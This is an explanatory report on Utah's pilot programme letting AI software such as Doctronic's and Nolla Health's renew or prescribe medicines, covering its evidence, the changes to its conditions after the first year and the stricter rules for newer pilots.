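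The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that the FDA should set the conditions, because its main duty is patient safety, whereas Utah's office also has to encourage innovation. It points out that Doctronic's evidence before launch was a comparison with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched theirs 99.2% of the time. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine for years.

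The state's best defence is that a small, supervised pilot can produce evidence that nobody has yet, and that the state can cancel the agreement at any time. It has also changed the conditions in response to criticism, but it made most of these changes after patients had started using the service. An outside review before then could have raised the same points.

### After the first year

The agreement's 12 months ended in late October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it would have to decide on any continuation, and its page had not announced a decision by 24 October. By then, the office had removed flecainide and butalbital (a sedative used in some headache tablets) from the list of medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme.

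Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments to patients who have not had them before. Nolla's software decides on new treatments, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do, but it can choose only from eight creams and gels.

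Some conditions are stricter this time. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. For pilots that start new treatments, the state requires at least 95% agreement with doctors before it relaxes supervision. Doctronic's original agreement lists this rate as a measure but sets no minimum, and Doctronic's 91% would not meet the new standard. The state also says that outside auditors will stress-test the safeguards of these newer systems. Nothing in Doctronic's agreement comes as close to requiring a test against attacks, but the state has not specified which attacks the auditors must try.
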